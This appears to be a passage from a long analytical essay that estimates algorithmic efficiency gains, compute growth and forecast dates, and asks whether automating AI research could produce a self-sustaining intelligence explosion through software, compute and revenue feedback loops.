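| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Uncertainty range |
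|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |

Scher's two figures come from the same data. For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median across the levels was 16-fold a year, and the average, weighted by how much he trusted each level, was about 60-fold, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

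This method relies on only a few models at each level, so one pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute required for that performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

Statistical models, which fit one trend to many AI systems, avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. In one paper, Ho assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Because developers actually differ in both, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and use tools, because few companies disclose how much compute they spend on it.

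The estimates also measure different things. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation therefore appears as a large efficiency gain in any estimate that leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Only followers can save compute this way, because the leader has no better model to learn from. The highest rates are therefore a poor guide to when automated research will first arrive.

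The agreement among the lower estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year: a guess by Dario Amodei, one that measures training, and one from *The Price of Progress* (2025) that measures the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* divided the fall in prices for openly available models by the improvement in hardware to get threefold. Using prices for openly available models reduces the effect of competition on the figure.

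Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 avoids some of these problems. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a standard test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. For the frontier, a gain of three- to tenfold a year seems most plausible.

The difference between those rates matters more than a moderate slowdown in compute growth. The next table shows when a developer would reach Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP, starting from the Grok 4 run in mid-2025 and counting efficiency gains since mid-2022. In the slowdown columns, the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year after that. The last column assumes efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute growth.

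| Yearly gain in efficiency | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Compute and efficiency both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Early 2032 | Spring 2033 | Summer 2034 |
| 6× | Early 2030 | Mid-2030 | Early 2031 |
| 10× | Early 2029 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2029 |
| 16× | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |

These dates are only as reliable as the 10³⁶ figure. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the date in the first column would be about two and a half years later at 3× and almost two years later at 10×. The slowdown would then cause much longer delays.

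### Would efficiency keep improving if compute didn't?

Defenders of the cost argument can reply that better algorithms come partly from more compute, so efficiency gains might shrink if compute stopped growing. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and small tests can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work well at small scale but fail at large scale.

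Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into their model. Once growth has settled down, their equation for algorithmic progress implies that

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute for experiments quadruples each year, efficiency should therefore improve about 3.7-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold they found in the data.

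If experimental compute stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but far less. With β equal to 1, efficiency would improve about 7.6-fold over five years of flat compute, compared with more than 700-fold on the old trend. On this view, falling requirements can't prevent a long compute slowdown from stalling an intelligence explosion, because the slowdown would also make requirements fall much more slowly.

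The historical data can't confirm or refute this. Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew quickly over the same years, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. One attempt to separate the effects of labour and experimental compute, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Whitfill and colleagues assumed complete dependence on compute in their model because the assumption was plausible and simple.

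Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. If compute growth halved while the number of staff kept rising by 60% a year, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

Recent evidence suggests that AI progress depends less on compute growth. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was the most likely reason. METR's finding that compute didn't explain Anthropic's faster progress also suggests a weaker dependence. But Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly at the time. Neither observation shows what would happen if compute stopped growing, and some efficiency gains may appear only in larger training runs.

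### Dating automation by the length of tasks

Forecasters can estimate when AI will be able to do AI research without guessing how much compute that needs, by extrapolating the length of tasks models can complete. METR found that the length of task a model completes half the time, called its time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster can extend that trend to the length of a research project.

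Whitfill and colleagues connect this trend to compute. In their model,

growth of the time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where 0.454 comes from their comparison of the Llama and Qwen models. Adding the dependence of efficiency on compute gives the following long-run results.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the horizon to double |
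|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.7× | 7 months |
| 2.5× | 2.4× | 10 months |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 23 months |

The first row matches the trend that METR observed, which supports the model. The other rows show that a fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would be a moderate setback, but at 1.5-fold growth each doubling would take more than three times as long as at fourfold.

The delays are longest for the most demanding milestones, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, the delay for month-long tasks is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. If extra compute brings diminishing gains in task length, as a slight flattening in the data suggests, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

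Since Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025, task length has grown much faster than the trend they started from. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A few months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

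Starting from those 12 hours, and counting 167 working hours to a month and 2,000 to a year, the dates are as follows.

| Time for the horizon to double | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Even at the old rate of progress, AI would be able to do month-long tasks about a year earlier than in the original extrapolation, because the starting point is higher. That is also before compute growth is likely to slow much.

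The faster trend is a problem for the model itself. If task length grows in proportion to compute, a doubling time of four months instead of seven would require compute to grow about elevenfold a year instead of fourfold, and it hasn't grown that fast. Developers may have found better training methods, or AI may already be speeding up research, as METR concluded it was at Anthropic. Either would mean progress depends less strictly on compute than the model assumes.

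But METR can't follow the trend much further with its current tests, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Nobody has measured whether AI can do month-long tasks, and a system that fails half of them would need people to catch the failures. Task length is also better evidence about automated coding than about automated research, because an AI that succeeds at long programming tasks may still be bad at choosing a good research question, which is where the agents in the two-paper test fell short.

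### The forecasts beside the slowdown

Published forecasts for research automation and general AI run from 2028 to 2050, largely because they are about different achievements.

| Source | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI that automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
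| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at almost all non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

OpenAI's date is a goal set by a company with an interest in sounding confident. OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, the month it had aimed for, but it judged for itself whether it had succeeded. Chan and colleagues call their date a tentative extrapolation. Chan's 21 co-authors include Pachocki, people from Anthropic, and academics with no stake in either company.

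The figures from Metaculus, a forecasting website, are from July 2026. Its definition of a general AI system also requires the ability to assemble a model car, which AI research doesn't require. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Its definition requires AI to do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, medicine and teaching as well as AI research. Its dates assume that such AI will arrive before 2100.

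AI research may well be automated long before those other jobs. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies have more data about their own work than about anyone else's. So someone could expect automated AI research in 2030 and still agree with the experts' date of 2050.

On the estimates above, the leading developers' compute growth will probably slow from fourfold towards 2.5-fold a year in 2028 or 2029, and towards 1.5-fold in the early 2030s. AI will probably do nearly all the coding at leading companies before then, since it already writes most of their code. Automated research could arrive before or after the first slowdown. On the optimistic dates it would arrive just before, but a delay of a year or two would put it after.

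The two sets of dates also depend on each other. If AI clearly begins to replace researchers in 2028, investors will have a strong reason to keep paying, and the slowdown may come later. If AI is still failing at independent research by then, money may become scarce and the slowdown may come sooner.

### If AI misses the window

Automated AI research is most likely to arrive in the years when compute is growing fast, because developers then try a wider range of compute levels each year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year before the slowdown, the same increase will take more than a year afterward.

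Suppose that at the start of 2027 the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six tenfold increases of effective compute. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, developers would cover about three and a half of those increases by the start of 2030, which would give them a 59% chance of reaching the threshold by then. If they hadn't reached it, it would lie somewhere in the remaining two and a half, and their chance of reaching it during 2030 would depend on how much growth had slowed.

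| Growth in 2030 | Chance of reaching the threshold that year |
|---|---|
| Compute 4×, efficiency 3.7× | 47% |
| Compute 1.5×, efficiency 3.7× | 30% |
| Compute 1.5×, efficiency 1.5× | 14% |

Even in the last row, developers would cover the remaining range by about 2037. All these chances would be too high if the threshold lies far beyond this range, or if present methods can never produce an automated researcher. But if more effective compute can eventually produce one, a slowdown would only delay it, probably by several years if efficiency depends heavily on compute and by much less if it doesn't.

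## Once AI does the research, does progress still depend on more compute and money?

AI companies have so far sped up their research by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI could replace the researchers, better algorithms would also speed up research, because the same chips could run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Those researchers would then find still better algorithms. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this loop could produce extremely fast progress without any additional chips.

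On this route, a developer has to keep its data centres running but doesn't have to build bigger ones. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which costs about $16 billion a year at the earlier estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, including equipment. OpenAI already spends more than that, so a software explosion wouldn't have to wait for a trillion-dollar data centre. The main extra cost would be lost revenue if the company moved chips from customers to research.

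Software improvements also feed back into AI research faster than hardware improvements do. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

### How many AI researchers could existing chips run?

By October 2025, OpenAI had enough compute to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks, according to *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). Chan and colleagues apply the same method to AI researchers. They start from the roughly ten trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They treat this as a researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers.

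The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The earlier estimate of at least millions of researchers uses the low end, two million.

Those AI researchers would have few chips left for experiments. Suppose a company has 5,000 human researchers and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is 340 per human researcher. If half the chips ran 10 million AI researchers and the other half ran their experiments, each AI researcher would get about two hours a day on a single H100.

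Extra AI researchers may also add less than extra people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed human contributors and estimated that their work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress flattened out after a few thousand dollars. The test was a single run on one small problem. If the pattern holds more widely, millions of AI researchers would use up the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

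### When does the loop speed up?

A larger workforce speeds up progress only if it grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the *returns to research* (r), the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles.

The equation for algorithmic progress given earlier had experimental compute as its input. If research labour takes its place and AI does all the research, the number of researchers rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

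A^(λ−β)

where λ measures how much extra researchers add to the pace of discovery and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. When r is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the work.

The table shows the two cases with β set to 1. It assumes that better software initially doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace that Chan and colleagues use.

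| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes if r = 1.4 | Time it takes if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 8.4 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| All five | 14 months | 36 months |

In both cases efficiency rises 32-fold, but it takes 14 months in one and three years in the other. The gap then keeps widening.

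The best available estimates favour the faster case. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research in 2025 and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

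However, two of the three uncertainty ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and may miss much of the work inside companies. Their data also come from years when compute was growing fast. If that growth made some of the discoveries possible, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

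Other studies add less independent support than they seem to. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the speed-up in more detail, but it relies heavily on the same earlier estimates as Eth and Davidson.

### Are more researchers as good as better ones?

The simple model treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a small number of strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

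Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks, so each gets less compute.

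Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Efficiency is the likelier obstacle because its estimate is barely above that threshold. After allowing for uncertainty in every input, the model produces an explosion in 49% of simulations. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. As the previous section showed, estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ widely.

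Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments and for training their successors. A shortage of either could prevent an explosion that the model predicts, so the 49% isn't a forecast of how likely an explosion is.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whether such a shortage would matter depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when a farmer who is short of tractors hires more labourers. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, which is why a taxi company with ten cars gains nothing by hiring a thousandth driver.

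AI research could be like either. With more time to think, researchers might design better experiments and need fewer of them. But if every promising idea needs a large test before anyone can trust it, extra researchers will mostly add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

Economists measure the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The next table holds compute fixed and uses a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight.

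| Increase in research labour | Increase in research if σ = 2 | Increase in research if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 1.98× |
| 10,000× | 2,550× | Just under 2× |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research output. A software-only intelligence explosion would then require progress so self-reinforcing that human researchers could already set one off by themselves, and nobody has seen that happen.

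Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the companies switched heavily towards compute, then compute and staff are probably substitutes.

Their first model showed this, with an estimated σ of 2.58. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

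Their second model replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its latest training run. These experiments have become more expensive relative to staff because training runs have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

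Neither result is strong. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and staff numbers include people who don't do research. The second result has a more serious problem because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, so they couldn't observe what a company does when that number changes. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. In 2024, OpenAI spent far more on compute for research than for final training runs, which also makes the assumption look doubtful.

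Eth and Davidson reply that compute for experiments needn't run out. They point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could support more of them each year. This works if experiments can stay the same size, but the saving disappears if they must keep up with frontier models. An algorithm that is twice as efficient halves the compute needed to test a model as good as last year's, but it also lets the developer train a better model on the same chips. Testing that better model still takes as many chips as before.

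The dispute therefore depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Scaling laws show that some extrapolation works. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale is good enough, a developer can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-scale test. If that ratio stays fixed, research becomes cheaper, but compute and money still limit progress. To remove that limit, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, and nobody has shown that they can.

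### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Even a correct idea may be of little use without a large training run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about an eightfold gain at small scale and a hundredfold gain at the frontier. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

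Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000. AI researchers could go on discovering excellent algorithms that nobody had a large enough computer to use.

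But past discoveries may help most at large scale because developers were looking for ones that would. A company that expects to have five times as much compute next year has little reason to look for algorithms that work best on this year's. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do. So Gundlach's finding is a good reason to lower estimates based on past progress, but it doesn't prove that progress would stop if compute were fixed.

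### How long does it take to train a successor?

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run, AI researchers who could find a better algorithm in a day would still have to wait months for the model that used it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines the *generation time* as the time needed to go once round the loop. Most models of an explosion leave it out, because in their equations each improvement feeds back instantly. In the first column of the table of doublings above, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, so any minimum generation time would prevent it.

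Progress can be very fast even if each generation of models takes some minimum time. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency. If a generation takes at least three months, efficiency grows at most 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at today's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. If the minimum is one month, efficiency can grow about 4,000-fold a year. Each generation might also more than double efficiency, because millions of AI researchers could find many improvements while waiting for the next training run. Growth can then keep accelerating even though the generation time stays the same.

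Ord expects progress in an intelligence explosion to speed up at first, as AI replaces people and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress may settle into steady but very fast exponential growth. He expects it to level off eventually as improvements run out. That could happen at the limit of what any algorithm can do on the available chips, or far below it, for example because of a lack of training data.

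Retraining also uses scarce chips. If final runs take a tenth of a developer's R&D compute, training five times as many models of the same size would take half of it, leaving much less for experiments and for running AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs and expensive experiments could slow an intelligence explosion, but think a developer could find ways around both. One is to use more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs. But an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also increase the run's effective compute. If efficiency rises fourfold, a developer whose runs take three months can keep that length and use four times as much effective compute, train a model equal to the old one in about three weeks, or use twice as much effective compute in a six-week run.

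Another option is to avoid retraining from scratch. In a 2023 paper, Davidson and three colleagues argued that changes made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, can greatly improve it at low cost. Such changes may take days instead of months. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could keep going for long by themselves. For example, an agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains will soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

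### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid many of these disputes by measuring the whole loop. By their condition, AI progress can accelerate without more people or compute if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5, which means that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

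The second factor must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The real gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points.

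At 9%, the loop slows. When efficiency doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much research effort. The better models add 4.5 points, which raises research effort by only about 48%, so people and money have to supply the rest.

All three inputs are weak, and plausible changes to them move the threshold to either side of 9%.

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
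| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% |
| Research effort grows fourfold a year instead of threefold | 19% |
| A gain in efficiency raises capability half as much as an equal gain in compute | 31% |

The first row that changes the result assumes tenfold growth in efficiency, which is Ho's best guess from 2026. The calculation may also understate how fast research effort is growing, because it leaves out the compute that companies use to run their own AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The last row reflects Gundlach's finding that better algorithms and more compute aren't interchangeable, though its factor of a half is only an illustration.

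The 9% figure also has problems. Staff surveys can overstate the gains from AI, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggested, and the staff in this survey were using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be only about 4% per point.

An average can also hide a recent increase. Suppose the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive as they were originally, and the last six raised that to four times. Each of the first ten points then increased productivity by about 4%, and each of the last six by about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

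Crossing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee a lasting explosion. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI reduced the compute for that step to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

### When revenue becomes part of the loop

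If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, the loop between revenue and compute described earlier can make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues add it to their condition, which then has three parts:

- **Software:** Better algorithms raise capability, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **Training compute and data:** More capable AI raises revenue, which pays for larger training runs and more data, and these raise capability directly.
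- **Research compute:** The same revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, who find better algorithms.

Progress accelerates if the three add up to more than 1. In symbols, the condition is

ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]
+ ε(Y,C) · [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
+ ε(C,A) · ε(Y,C) · [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] > 1

where ε(X,Z) is the percentage change in X caused by a 1% change in Z. A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the rate at which researchers add to it. C is capability, Y is revenue or economic output, T is training compute, D is data, E is compute for experiments, and K is compute for running AI researchers. The formula assumes that a 1% rise in Y buys 1% more of each kind of compute and data.

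Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the two economic parts, but rough estimates are possible. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 16-fold between the end of 2024 and August 2026, while Claude gained roughly 16 points. If better models and the spread of AI to new customers each account for a fourfold increase, one more point raises revenue by about 9%. The estimates also assume that compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and they leave out data. The table compares them with the whole economy, where, by the estimate given earlier, 1% more AI compute has added less than 0.03% to output.

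| Part of the condition | A leading AI company | The whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Training compute | 0.56 | Less than 0.03 |
| Research compute | 0.38 | Less than 0.02 |
| Total | 1.5 | About 0.6 |

For a single company, the total is well above 1 even though the software loop is too weak by itself. The revenue in the payoff argument therefore becomes part of the explosion. It helps pay for training until AI reaches the threshold, and it also lowers the threshold, because a software loop of 0.56 is enough if sales add at least 0.44.

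The figure for a company holds only while 1% more money buys 1% more compute. If the leading developers' spending became a large part of world output, the second column would apply instead.

Revenue also depends on AI having abilities that customers want. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, but improve more slowly at messier work. The loop of AI improving its own software could then accelerate without bringing in much more money.

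Several feedback loops can together produce an explosion even when none could alone. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derive the general condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Suppose 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, and 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Progress in each field would slow down if the other stopped improving. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

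This kind of explosion would be slower than one in software alone because of the construction times described earlier. If each generation of models took three months to develop, eight could pass in the two years it takes to build a large data centre with revenue from the first generation.

At first, a developer with rapidly growing revenue could gain compute quickly by outbidding other companies for existing chips. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so even if it rented all the rest, its compute would grow only about ninefold. After that, it would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

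The two loops could therefore alternate. A software explosion might stop after a few months because AI researchers had run out of useful small experiments, or because their best algorithms needed larger training runs. When the next data centres opened, perhaps a year or two later, the developer could test some of the many ideas that had been waiting for more compute, and progress might speed up again. This would require investors to keep funding the data centres in the meantime.
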